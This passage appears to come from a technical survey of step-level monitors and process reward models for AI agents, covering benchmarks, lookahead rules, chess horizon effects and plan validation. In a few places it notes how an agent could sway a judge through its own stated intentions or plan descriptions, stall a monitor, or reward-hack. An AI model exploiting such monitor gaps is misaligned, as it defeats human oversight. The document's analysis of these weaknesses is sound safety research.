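MathShepherd's model rejected nearly three quarters of the repaired solutions, compared with about a fifth of the clean ones. Even the best of the three models made six times as many errors on the repaired solutions as on the clean ones.

Yang and colleagues address the problem with two labeling rules. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is right. In an invented example of how the labels differ, a solver working out 12 × 15 + 20 gets the multiplication wrong.

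| Step | Once wrong, always wrong | Propagation and cessation | Sampled continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 170 | wrong | wrong | right, if a later step repairs it |
| 170 + 20 = 190 | wrong | wrong | right, if a later step repairs it |
| No, 12 × 15 is 180 | wrong | right | right |
| 180 + 20 = 200 | wrong | right | right |

Yang and colleagues collected 1.7 million samples labeled by a language model that applied their two rules, and trained their own reward model on them. When this reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to problems from a standard mathematics test, 81.6 percent of its picks were right, compared with 77.8 percent for the next best reward model. When it instead chose among eight candidates at every step, its lead was only one percentage point, 75.0 percent against 74.0.

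The results for single steps bear more directly on vetoes. On solutions from a model that corrects itself, Skywork's reward model accepted only 35 percent of the correct steps and MathShepherd's only 38 percent, while the new model accepted 81 percent. If used to approve or block steps, Skywork's model would therefore block almost two thirds of the correct ones. However, 94 percent of the steps it accepted were correct, compared with 85 percent for the new model, so part of the new model's gain comes from accepting steps more leniently.

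The last column of the example shows the opposite mistake. A popular way to label steps without human help is to have a model continue the solution several times from a given step. The step usually counts as right if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. A capable model will often fix an earlier mistake and reach the correct answer despite the error, so the wrong step is labeled right.

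Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, correct for this in two stages. First, a language model checks whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly revises the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step, even though its final answer is right. Second, they train a reward model on the cleaned labels, use it to rescore every step, and replace a label with the model's score wherever the two differ by more than a set threshold. They repeat this for several rounds.

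On ProcessBench, which tests how well a judge finds the first error in a solution, the average F1 score (a combined measure of correct alarms and missed errors) rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after both. The effect on choosing answers was smaller. With raw labels, picking the best of eight solutions gave 71.5 percent correct answers, below the 72.7 percent the solver got from a single attempt with no reward model. After both stages, it gave 75.9 percent, about the same as the 75.8 percent from taking the most common answer among the eight.

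The two corrections are compatible, because a judge can mark a mistake as wrong and its repair as right. But both were designed for cases where a solver makes a mistake and a later step removes it. Neither set of experiments separately tests the case where a solver gives up correct work because the plan requires it.

Xie and colleagues' rule could even lead to wrong judgments when applied to actions. In the slower route to replacing the library, the agent first copies the old code into the project and later deletes the copy, as planned. The rule requires an explicit correction, so a careful judge would not mark the copying as a mistake, but a careless one might take the deletion as proof that it was one.

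Labels from sampled continuations suit actions better than they suit algebra. An edit that breaks sixty tests is acceptable if the agent can still reach the goal from there, which is roughly what the continuations measure. But the label depends on which model writes the continuations. Yang and colleagues labeled 1,000 solutions with each of two models, and the labels agreed on only 79 percent of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. If the model were too weak to repair the forty files, the first library edit would be labeled a mistake.

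### Exploration, detours and corrections in tool use

Agents that search the web or operate applications often take steps that are neither right nor wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a separate label for these steps. The benchmark contains 1,000 runs by five agents on 200 tasks, including web research and customer service, and human experts labeled all 8,509 steps.

A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or counterproductive. Opening a sensible link that turns out to be dead gets 0. Finding an earlier mistake and acting to correct it gets +1. After a mistake, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent fixes the error or moves to an unrelated part of the task. This is similar to Yang and colleagues' pair of rules. Two experts labeled each run independently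 and agreed on 89.1 percent of steps.

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6 percent of them, and the weakest, a small Llama model, on 35.3 percent. Finding the first error in a run was harder, and the best model did so in 65.8 percent of runs. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may well do better.

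The judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled +1. Even a judge that never used the neutral label would lose little overall accuracy, because neutral steps make up only 3 to 10 percent of the total, depending on the type of task and whether the run succeeded. According to Fan and colleagues, neutral steps are hard to judge because the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, from what the agent does with the result.

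The two judges whose mistakes Fan and colleagues broke down leaned toward approval, so they would approve more exploration than they blocked. That is mildly reassuring about false vetoes, but these judges read each run with its later steps included, and a step monitor has to decide before those steps exist. The benchmark also has no label for a necessary reversal. An expert who had seen the whole library replacement would probably give the first edit +1, as a valid decision, but a judge who had seen only the sixty failing tests could follow the same instructions and call it counterproductive.

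Another benchmark, CUAStepBench, handles such cases with a stricter definition of error. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it from 278 runs in which agents operated 177 applications through the screen. Human labelers marked a step as wrong only if it harmed the final result or if a later step used its wrong result. A detour that the agent recovered from counts as correct.

By this criterion, the first library edit is correct if the agent goes on to repair the files, but an error if the agent stops after the edit. This is a sensible way to grade a finished run, and it treats necessary reversals fairly. However, a monitor could apply the criterion before the action only by predicting what the agent will do next.

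The criterion is hard for judges to apply even in hindsight. Shang, Liu and colleagues later tested their own judge on the same benchmark in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026). Only about 500 of the 5,634 labeled steps are errors, so a judge can get most steps right and still raise many false alarms. The last column of the table is estimated from the other two columns and these totals.

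| Judge | Errors it flags | Flags that are right | Correct steps it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with two large models | 43.0% | 48.7% | about 4% |
| SeekJudge with a specially trained small model | 33.1% | 44.5% | about 4% |
| Shang and colleagues, 27-billion-parameter model | 57.0% | 30.9% | about 12% |

In every row, more than half of the flags are false alarms. The runs average about 20 steps. If each flag were a veto and false alarms were independent, a run of 20 correct steps would avoid a veto about 40 percent of the time at the lower false-alarm rate and 7 percent at the higher one. The published figures don't show how many of the false alarms fall on reversals.

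SeekJudge's instructions give conflicting guidance on necessary backward steps. SeekJudge sorts steps into nine classes, each with a score for use in training. Reversing an earlier wrong action is an "error correction" and scores 0.05. A step that fits none of the more specific classes is "off path" and scores -0.05 if it reverses progress "toward a correct state". But the instructions also define an off-path step as one that an ideal agent who knew the right approach would not have taken, and an ideal agent would lift block A. A necessary reversal is therefore off path under the progress test but neutral under the ideal-agent test, and the verdict may depend on whether the judge counts a temporary loss as reversing progress.

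A misjudged reversal should have little effect on training, at least in the version that Wan and colleagues recommend. They average the step scores over the run, double the average and add it to a score for the whole run, which lies between 0 and 1. In a run of 15 steps, one off-path label lowers the total by 2 × 0.05 / 15, or less than 0.007. In a variant, they added twice the step's score directly to the reward for that step, which raises the penalty on a reversal to 0.1. The variant lowered average success on test tasks by 3.4 percentage points for one agent and left it nearly unchanged for the other. Nobody knows whether misjudged reversals contributed to the drop.

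Shang and colleagues' judge differs mainly in how much of the run it evaluates at once. It first divides the run into groups of steps that serve the same subgoal, based on the agent's stated intentions. It then evaluates each step in light of the later steps in its group, and finally reassesses each group in light of all the others. On a third benchmark, which has human labels for key good and bad actions, this method was 81.2 percent accurate, compared with 73.4 percent for cutting the run into fixed windows of five screenshots and 75.4 percent for treating the whole run as one group.

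If an agent described its first library edit as part of the switch to the new library, such a judge would evaluate the edit together with the repairs. But the grouping relies on the agent's own account, so an agent could influence it by what it writes, as with Zhao and colleagues' judge.

### Robots that drop things and robots that put them back

Models that score robot progress come closest to the progress measure φ, because they assign a number to every moment of a task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 methods and discuss a case that is a necessary reversal on a small scale. A robot has a poor grip on an object, so it draws back to grasp it again. The verdict depends on what the model measures progress against:

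- A model that compares the scene with a picture of the goal can read the retraction as a loss.
- A model trained on the timing of successful demonstrations can credit the retraction whether or not it helps.
- A model that first writes out a procedure can credit the retraction if the procedure includes it.

Liang and colleagues also tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. One of their four test suites contains accidents in which a robot achieves a condition and then loses it. The models' moment-by-moment scores followed the course of the run more closely than the actual state of the task. Scores for whole runs were better, and the strongest were good enough to rank and filter finished attempts, but one model that filtered them well was the worst of all at detecting regressions.

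A model whose score always rises with time would never cause a false veto, because it would never record a loss. But it would approve the dropped cup as well as the retraction, and a designer who tested it only on sound plans with backward steps would not discover that it also approves mistakes.

The usual test for these models encourages the problem because it checks whether later frames get higher scores, and any score that rises with time will pass. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that the test can penalize a model for correctly showing a drop in progress. They recorded 3,156 robot runs on two tasks, handling parcels and storing medicine bottles, and marked the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. All the runs succeeded, and 263 included a mistake.

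They used these marks to construct the scores that a model should learn. The score rises evenly through each stage, except during an error, when it falls at most as fast as it had been rising. It then climbs again toward the end of the stage. Human labels determine whether the score rises or falls, but the formula sets the size of the drop, so a model trained on these scores learns that a drop is a setback but not how serious it is.

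Their model outputs several possible progress values with probabilities, and they compared two ways of reducing these to one number. On the bottle task, taking the median at each frame gave an average error of 6.0 points out of 100, while choosing the likely value closest to the previous estimate gave 3.3. On the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test runs contained a mistake, the choice of method made almost no difference. An earlier model trained on the same targets had an error of 3.5 points on the bottles and did slightly better at ranking moments by progress, so the new model's advantage over existing methods is modest.

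The losses that Wang and colleagues marked are all accidents. A model trained on them may learn to lower its score whenever an object leaves the gripper, even if the robot puts the object down on purpose, and it could not learn the difference from the training scores.

*ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies of trained judges that makes going back part of the task. One of its instructions is to move each of three red blocks onto a green mat and back to its original place, one at a time. The task has six steps, and the three that undo a placement are progress too. In the episode shown, the model's score rises when a block goes onto the mat and falls again when the robot returns it. A zero-tolerance monitor that used this score would stop the robot on its first return, before it had finished with the first block or started on the other two.

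The blocks episode is one example from a larger experiment that suggests why the score falls. Zhang and colleagues assembled 120 episodes of 24 tasks in which the current picture doesn't show how far the robot has come, because that depends on what happened earlier. Five progress models were off by 16 to 31 points out of 100 on average. Models that had access to earlier frames had the same trouble. When the researchers gave each model a description of the current step instead of the overall instruction, along with the point in the task where that step began, the error fell to between 3 and 7 points.

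Much of that improvement comes from the hint. The episodes have 4.6 steps on average, each worth an equal share of progress. If progress rose evenly within each step, someone who knew the current step and always guessed its midpoint would be off by about 5.4 points on average. Four of the five models did somewhat better than that and one did worse. When each model had to start from its own previous estimate instead of the true position, the error fell by 7 to 70 percent. The models can evidently follow a step once someone tells them which step it is, which is the information that matters for a necessary reversal.

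Zhang and colleagues then had other models supply the hint. One model uses the frames to describe the current step and how the scene should look when it is done. The progress model scores the step, and a separate checker decides whether the expected change has happened. With this help, the error of one progress model fell from 25.4 to 9.3 points without retraining. When the checker no longer received the description of the expected change, the average error rose to 17.5, and the number of episodes that stalled because the checker never confirmed a step rose from 7 to 40. In the blocks task, a checker given a description of the first block back on its blue mat can count the return as a finished step. Without that description, it registers the return as a block leaving the place where the robot just put it.

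## Looking several steps ahead before judging one

The checker in the blocks task could count a return as progress because another model had described how the scene should look afterwards. A step monitor can get similar help by predicting where the next few actions lead. Suppose it approves an action in state s_t if

φ(ŝ_{t+k}) ≥ φ(s_t)

where ŝ_{t+k} is the state it predicts k steps after s_t, counting the proposed action as the first step. If the plan ends sooner, the monitor uses the final state. With k = 1, this is the zero-tolerance rule.

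In the rebuilding problem, where block A has to come off B and go back on later, the number of satisfied subgoals starts at 1, then goes to 0, 1 and 2. If the monitor looks one step ahead (k = 1), it compares 0 with 1 and vetoes the first move. With k = 2, it compares 1 with 1, finds no loss and approves. With k = 3, it compares 2 with 1 and finds a gain.

A rule that requires only no net loss is fairly lenient, because the agent could put C on A and take it off again forever, and the score would stay at 1. A monitor that looked three steps ahead and required a gain would approve only the right first move, because only that move can lead to the finished tower within three steps.

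### How long the window has to be

The lookahead window has to reach a state where the score has recovered, so its minimum length depends on how long the score stays down, not on how far it drops.

| Plan and measure | Scores | Smallest k that approves every step |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding problem, subgoals | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Hobbits and orcs, travelers across | 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6 | 2 |
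| Korf's twelve moves in the Eight Puzzle, pieces in place | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
| Library, passing tests | 200, 140, then up to 200 | 41 |

A longer window isn't always better, though. In the river puzzle, the monitor approves all eleven crossings with k = 2 but vetoes the fourth with k = 3. Three travelers are across before the fourth crossing, but only two after the sixth, when the boat has just come back. With k = 4, the monitor approves every crossing again.

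The two paths in the MONA paper, worth 91 and −91, show how much the number of steps a monitor looks ahead, k, can matter. If the score is the running total of rewards, the good path runs 0, 1, −9, 91 and the bad one 0, −1, 9, −91. A monitor with k = 1 or k = 3 approves the first step of the good path and vetoes the first step of the bad one. With k = 2, it gets both wrong. Farquhar and colleagues note that optimizing over the full run is always at least as good as optimizing over fewer steps.

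The monitor could instead accept an action if the score recovers at *any* point within the window. Lengthening the window would then never turn an approval into a veto. But this rule would approve the bad path at k = 2 and again at k = 3, even though the window then includes the loss of 100.

The other obstacle to a long window is the number of continuations to check. If b actions are possible in every state, there are b^k continuations of length k. With ten plausible edits at each point, the library case has 10^41 continuations of forty-one edits, nearly all of them useless. A monitor that samples a few of these will probably miss the forty repairs and veto the first edit. It could instead check only the continuation the agent intends, but then it relies on the agent to describe its plan honestly.

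### The horizon effect

Chess programs have the same problem. A typical program searches a fixed number of *plies* ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting the pieces. Events after the last ply don't affect its choice unless the score already reflects them. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named the resulting errors the *horizon effect*.

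Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example with a search of three plies. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. If the bishop retreats, another pawn advances and the bishop is lost. But the program, playing White, finds that it can first push a pawn to threaten a knight. Black captures that pawn and White retreats the bishop. The search ends there, before Black advances the pawn that traps the bishop, so the bishop appears safe. On the next turn the program looks for something else to give up, such as a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

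A monitor with a fixed window could make the same mistake by approving a series of workarounds that each postpone a failure until just after the window ends.

The opposite error, a false veto, occurs when the recovery lies beyond the search horizon. In another of Berliner's positions, White can sacrifice the queen and force checkmate in a sequence of 19 plies. A former world champion played it while facing twenty opponents at once. Programs of the time considered ten or more moves at each position and could search only about five plies deep, so their search reached the loss of the queen but stopped well short of the checkmate.

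Some programmers extended the most promising line by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. This caught threats that took one move to carry out, but not longer ones. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not solve the problem.

*Quiescence search* replaces the fixed end point with a test of whether the position has settled. If a capture would change the balance, the program follows captures until none remains, then counts the pieces. It can search deeper during this stage because it ignores most other moves.

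A monitor could apply the same idea to the library. It would count passing tests only when every file matched the installed version of the library. Until then, it would track only the repairs to files that didn't match. The window would then last for as many edits as the migration needed.

"Settled" is hard to define. In the bishop example, the program did run a quiescence search, but the search covered only captures, so it left out the pawn move that traps the bishop. Berliner proposed applying the same rules in both stages of the search, or recording each threat the program finds and checking it again before scoring. A monitor could similarly keep a list of the sixty broken tests and not treat the project as settled until each one passes.

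An agent might also leave the project unsettled indefinitely, so that the monitor never reaches a verdict. A limit on the number of unsettled steps would prevent this but would also bring back a fixed horizon.

### A rule that remembers recent scores

Two mathematical methods allow a score to get worse for a while and still give a long-run guarantee, and one of them needs no predictions.

A *line search* is part of many programs that minimize a function f. The program has chosen a direction and must decide how far to move. The usual rule accepts a move only if it lowers f by some minimum amount. Grippo, Lampariello and Lucidi (1986), in *A Nonmonotone Linesearch Technique for Newton's Method*, relaxed this rule. Their program accepts the next point x_{t+1} if

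f(x_{t+1}) ≤ max{f(x_t), f(x_{t−1}), …, f(x_{t−M})} − c

where M is the length of the program's memory and c is a small required gain that depends on the slope and the size of the move. The new value has to beat only the worst of the last M + 1 values, so it may be higher than the present one. Grippo and colleagues reported that this could save a considerable number of function evaluations. A strict rule can force a program to creep along the bottom of a narrow, curved valley, as Zhang and Hager (2004), in *A Nonmonotone Line Search Technique and Its Application to Unconstrained Optimization*, explain, while a looser one lets it cut across.

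The rule also ensures that f never rises above its starting value. At the first step the memory contains only that value, so the program can't accept an increase in f until it has lowered f.

For a monitor, where higher scores are better, the corresponding rule would drop the required gain and approve an action if the new score is no lower than the lowest of the last M + 1 scores. Under this rule, the monitor vetoes the first move in the rebuilding problem, a necessary reversal, because the only score in memory is 1 and the move lowers it to 0. In the Sussman anomaly, the monitor approves all five moves of STRIPS's plan, with scores of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. It allows the unnecessary reversal, in which the agent undoes its first subgoal, because a score of 0 is still in memory.

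A monitor that used this rule would need little compute and would keep the project from ever falling below its starting score. It therefore suits a task that starts from nothing and occasionally requires the agent to remove something it built along the way, but not the library case, where the test count starts at its maximum.

A fixed memory, like a fixed window, can also be too short. Zhang and Hager cite an example in which f stays level for longer and longer stretches between large drops. The program reaches the minimum, but for any fixed M, some stretch eventually fills the memory with equal values, and the next move fails the test because it doesn't lower f.

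Zhang and Hager's own method replaces the maximum with a weighted average of all earlier values. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much the old values count, and at 0 the rule becomes the strict one. For smooth functions with a lower bound, and directions that lead downhill steeply enough, they prove that the slope at the program's successive points comes arbitrarily close to zero. On 80 test problems, the method needed fewer evaluations on average than either the strict rule or the one with a maximum. But a point where the slope is near zero may not be the lowest point. An equivalent guarantee for an agent would ensure only that it settles somewhere, which could be short of finishing the task.

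### A proof that allows the score to rise

The other method comes from control theory, where an engineer may need to prove that a system returns to rest from any starting point. The standard proof uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which assigns a number to each state. V is continuous, zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, and it grows without limit far from the rest point. If V falls at every step, the system must approach the rest point, and a system displaced slightly from rest stays close to it.

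In 2008, Ahmadi and Parrilo, in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov Functions for Stability of Discrete Time Nonlinear and Switched Systems*, asked why V should have to fall at every step if it only needs to reach zero in the end. They replaced that requirement with

τ(V_{t+2} − V_t) + (V_{t+1} − V_t) < 0

where τ is a fixed number, zero or more, that sets the weight of the two-step change. With τ = 0, this is the standard condition. With τ = 1, the present value must exceed the average of the next two.

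The guarantee is the same as before. The inequality implies that at least one of the next two values of V is lower than the current one, so some of the values form a decreasing sequence, which by continuity must converge to zero. The values in between must also shrink, because no single step can multiply V by more than 1 + τ.

In one of Ahmadi and Parrilo's examples, a single number x is multiplied at each step by a factor that depends on its size. The factor is 2/5 if x is at least 9, 3/4 from 7 up to 9, 3/2 from 6 up to 7, and 1/2 below 6. Starting from 8, the values are 8, 6, 9, 3.6, 1.8, and so on toward zero. If V is x, it rises from 6 to 9 in one step and from 8 to 9 in two, so neither a one-step nor a two-step comparison works at every point. The weighted sum, which adds the one-step change in V to τ times the two-step change, is negative at every point when τ = 1.5. For example, it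 is −0.5 at 8 and −0.6 at 6.

For the rebuilding problem, V can be the number of missing subgoals, which goes 1, 2, 1, 0. The two-step condition fails at the start for every τ, because V rises after one step and only returns to its starting value after two. Ahmadi and Parrilo also give a version that covers more steps, with a separate weight for each. If the three-step change has weight 2 and the two-step change has weight 0, the sum for the first move is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, so the condition holds there, and it holds for the rest of the plan too.

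They also prove that any such condition can be turned into a more complicated function that does fall at every step. In the rebuilding problem, with the weights just given, that function is

W_t = 3V_t + 2V_{t+1} + 2V_{t+2}

and its values are 9, 8, 3, 0. Lifting block A now counts as progress. Looking ahead therefore amounts to using a better progress measure, one that includes the predicted states.

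A monitor could adopt the requirement that the measure reach its best value only at the goal. The number of failing tests doesn't meet this requirement, because it is zero both before the library replacement begins and after the replacement is finished.

The monitor could not rely on the guarantee so easily. The proof assumes that the next state follows from the present one by a known rule and that the inequality holds at every state, but an agent may change its plan, and the monitor's predictions may be wrong. Suppose an agent keeps breaking tests while the monitor keeps predicting a recovery forty-one edits later. Each time, the monitor compares its prediction with the current score, which has fallen since the last prediction, so it could keep approving losses even if the recovery never comes. To prevent this, it could store each predicted score and stop approving losses if the actual score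 hasn't reached it by the predicted edit.

### Who predicts the continuation

In MONA, the overseer does the forecasting. Farquhar and colleagues allow forecasts that take as much effort as a tournament or an entire research project, because training can be delayed until the forecast is finished. A monitor that has to decide before every command runs doesn't have that much time.

Many recent systems use a language model as the predictor. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a *language world model* as a text generator that predicts the agent's next observation from the history and the current action. In the pattern that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls propose–simulate–score, the agent suggests several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a scorer picks the best. Ranking candidates is easier than approving or blocking a single action because it doesn't require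 deciding how much loss is acceptable.

WebDreamer uses a language model to predict the outcome of each candidate action on a website. Chen and Chen (2026) report in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* that WebDreamer raised a web agent's success rate from 26.0 to 37.0 percent on one benchmark.

Longer predictions are less reliable. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on computer tasks. The models correctly chose which of two screens would follow an action 77 to 86 percent of the time. When they wrote out a whole procedure, only 50 to 65 percent of their plans agreed with the software's tutorials, compared with 85 to 95 percent when they had a relevant tutorial to read. The samples were small, with 100 cases in the first test and 40 in the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three models tested, judged all the plans, including its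 own.

Mei and colleagues then built a system that finds tutorials and gives them to the world model before it simulates several steps. The table shows success rates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Tasks | Neither | Tutorials only | Lookahead only (WebDreamer) | Lookahead with tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs, tutorials available | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% |
| Websites, tutorials available | 28.9% | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% |
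| Desktop programs, tutorials scarce | 32.3% | 33.4% | 30.9% | 35.7% |

For the last row, Mei and colleagues wrote substitute tutorials from recordings of other tasks. In that row, lookahead alone did slightly worse than no lookahead. With the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet, lookahead alone made almost no difference (46.4 against 45.8 percent), while lookahead with the substitute tutorials reached 49.3 percent.

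They also varied the number of simulated steps from one to four. Without tutorials, success leveled off or declined beyond two steps. With tutorials, it improved up to about three steps and then fell. The likely cause is that each prediction builds on the errors of the previous one, whereas in the MONA example a longer horizon can do worse even if every prediction is right. If each prediction were independently 99 percent reliable, a monitor predicting all forty-one library edits would get the whole sequence right only about 66 percent of the time.

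Predictions also take time and computing power. The planner in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) calls a model once to suggest K actions, K times to predict their results, and once to choose. With five candidates, it makes seven calls to look one step ahead, while a standard agent makes one call per step. Mei and colleagues reduce the number of calls by writing out each multi-step simulation in one pass and by proposing several actions only when the agent is unsure.

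### Predictions by the agent itself

The agent is a convenient predictor because it already has a plan. But if the same model also judges the action, its predictions may add little to the information it already has.

Chen and Chen tested this in a text-based household simulation, where a planning program could calculate the best action exactly. At each of 1,590 decision points, a language model rated four actions, one of which could not be carried out. The researchers kept the scoring procedure the same and changed only a short note attached to each action.

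| Note attached to each action | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion | Gemma, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Seeing the true results of actions helped all three models choose the best one, but predicting the results themselves didn't. The smallest model described 86 percent of the impossible actions as if they had worked. The larger two made that mistake about a quarter of the time, but the impossible actions they recognized were mostly ones they would have rated lowest anyway.

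Predictions from a different model helped only if that model had more knowledge than the judge. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points but did not improve Gemma's, and Llama's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models. A monitor that uses the agent's own model to predict the outcome is therefore unlikely to judge a single action much more accurately.

Over whole games, however, Qwen's own predictions helped about as much as true results. When it rated its own suggested actions, it completed 81.3 percent of 134 games without notes, 90.3 percent with its predictions and 88.8 percent with true results. Yet when it followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a certain place, the object was there only 32 percent of the time. With notes that just repeated what it had last seen at each place, it completed 87.3 percent of the games. Chen and Chen conclude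 that writing a prediction helps mainly by restating information the model already has when it must choose an action.

Gemma's results are less encouraging. It completed 77.6 percent of the games when it acted on its first choice, but only 70.9 percent when it rated several suggestions. Looking ahead with its own predictions raised this to 76.9 percent, so lookahead only made up for most of the loss from the extra rating.

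These experiments looked one step ahead, and neither they nor Mei and colleagues' tests give separate results for tasks that force an agent to undo finished work. Even with a perfect one-step prediction, a monitor that counts subgoals would veto lifting block A. A language model might do better, since it can recognize what the move is for, but nobody has measured how often it does.

A judge's instructions also matter. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) has the agent read a simulated sequence of several steps and check it for "progress, contradictions, or missing subgoals" before acting. If the sequence stops while the tests are still broken, a judge with these instructions could object to a sound plan.

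### Other ways to look ahead

A predictor can also list the remaining actions without simulating their results. ProcVLM, one of the robot models that Liang and colleagues surveyed, writes out such a list and bases its progress score on it. In the rebuilding problem, a correct list would shrink from three moves to two when the agent lifts A, so the score would rise. But as Liang and colleagues point out, a wrong list produces a smooth score for the wrong procedure.

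A simulator written as a program is easier to check than one that generates text. *Mind-Studio* (2026) builds such programs for video games. Each program can run several steps ahead and draw the resulting screen, which the developers can compare pixel by pixel with the real game.

In a software project, an even better option is to try the whole plan on a scratch copy. The test-counting monitor already tries each edit on one, so it could let the agent make all forty-one edits there and run the tests at the end. It would have to wait for the agent to finish, but it would no longer have to guess whether the tests recover. This works as a check before the edits reach the real project, but using the results to give approval rewards in training would bring back the incentive for reward hacking. Also, an agent that sends emails or changes a live database often has no scratch copy that behaves like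 the real system.

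## Reviewing the whole plan instead of each action

With a scratch copy, an agent can finish the library replacement before anyone judges it. Alternatively, the agent can submit a list of all forty-one edits for a reviewer to judge before it makes any of them. For this plan-level review, the reviewer needs the steps in order, the purpose of each, and the state the agent expects to reach at the end. For the rebuilding problem, the agent would submit something like the first two columns of this table.

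| Step | Purpose | Subgoals that hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A to the table | Frees B to move | 0 |
| B onto C | Achieves "B on C" | 1 |
| A onto B | Restores "A on B" | 2 |

The first step still undoes a subgoal, but a reviewer who sees the whole plan can see which later step requires this and which one restores the subgoal. A step monitor doesn't have that information when it evaluates the first step alone.

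Reading the whole plan also reveals wasted moves. In STRIPS's five-move plan for the Sussman anomaly, the second move puts A on B and the third takes it off again. A reviewer who removed both moves would have the best plan. In the rebuilding problem, A also leaves B and returns, but B moves to C in the meantime, so neither move is wasted.

An automatic reviewer could confuse a reversal the plan needs with a redundant action. According to *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), the checker for robot plans in *VerifyLLM* (2025) looks for redundant actions as well as missing prerequisites. Such a checker has to track which steps depend on which, or it might cut the necessary reversal. *GNNVerifier* (2026) states that plan checkers often overlook these dependencies.

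### Running the plan in a model

If somebody has described formally what each action requires and changes, a program can check the plan by simulating it. The standard program is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe. It checked several thousand plans in an international planning competition. For a plan made of simple actions, it works as follows:

1. Start in the initial state.
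2. Check that everything the next action requires is true in the current state. If not, the plan fails.
3. Remove the facts that the action makes false and add those it makes true.
4. Repeat until the last action, then check that the final state satisfies the goal.

A plan that passes is *valid*. The full rebuilding plan is valid, but if the agent left out the first move, VAL would reject "B onto C" because A would still be on B. The verdict doesn't depend on how many subgoals are satisfied along the way, so VAL needs neither a progress measure nor a tolerance.

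Some conditions do have to hold throughout a plan. A spacecraft's battery must not fall below a minimum charge, even if it recovers by the end. VAL can check such *invariants* while an action is under way, since checking only the start and end isn't always enough. Howey and colleagues give the example of t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. A reviewer who looked only at the end state would miss that violation.

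*LexiCon* (2025) checks plans written by language models against constraints on what may happen during the plan, and also reports whether a valid plan is longer than necessary. STRIPS's five-move plan would count as valid but suboptimal. In the library case, a constraint that all 200 tests always pass would rule out the 41-edit plan and leave the 83-edit detour. Somebody has to decide explicitly which losses the plan may include. The constraint is right if customers are using the project while the agent edits it, but unnecessary if the agent is working on a copy.

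VAL's results are only as reliable as its description of the domain. Howey and colleagues also developed the program for space operations, where people wrote the plans because some goals were political, ambiguous or likely to change. VAL could still check whether a plan was executable and suggest repairs, but it could not check whether the plan served those goals.

### Language models as planners and reviewers

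Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. In their proposed framework, LLM-Modulo, a model writes a complete plan and outside critics examine it. "Hard" critics such as VAL check correctness, while "soft" critics, which may be language models, judge qualities such as style. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic accepts the plan. People help describe the domain and clarify the task, but they don't review each attempt.

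With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the model solved 82 percent of problems in the blocks world and 70 percent in a delivery domain. It solved only about 10 percent in a version of the blocks world disguised with misleading names, because it rarely proposed a plausible plan there. Rejecting a plan in this loop does little harm because the agent hasn't acted yet, whereas a step monitor may veto an action after the agent has already taken something apart.

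Language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used the plan validator VAL to check plans for 360 newly generated tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best conventional planner solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. In the blocks world, Gemini often took every tower apart before building anything, even where part of a tower was already right. Taking apart the correct part is a backward move even under Gupta and Nau's measure, which counts blocks in their final place. A monitor that rejects every backward step would therefore veto a plan that VAL accepts.

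Models have also become better at checking plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro review and revise its own plans, with no outside critic. Success on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8 to 89.3 percent. They instructed the model to go through the plan in order, check each action's preconditions and write down the resulting state, much as VAL does. A majority vote over five reviews brought the results close to those with a perfect checker.

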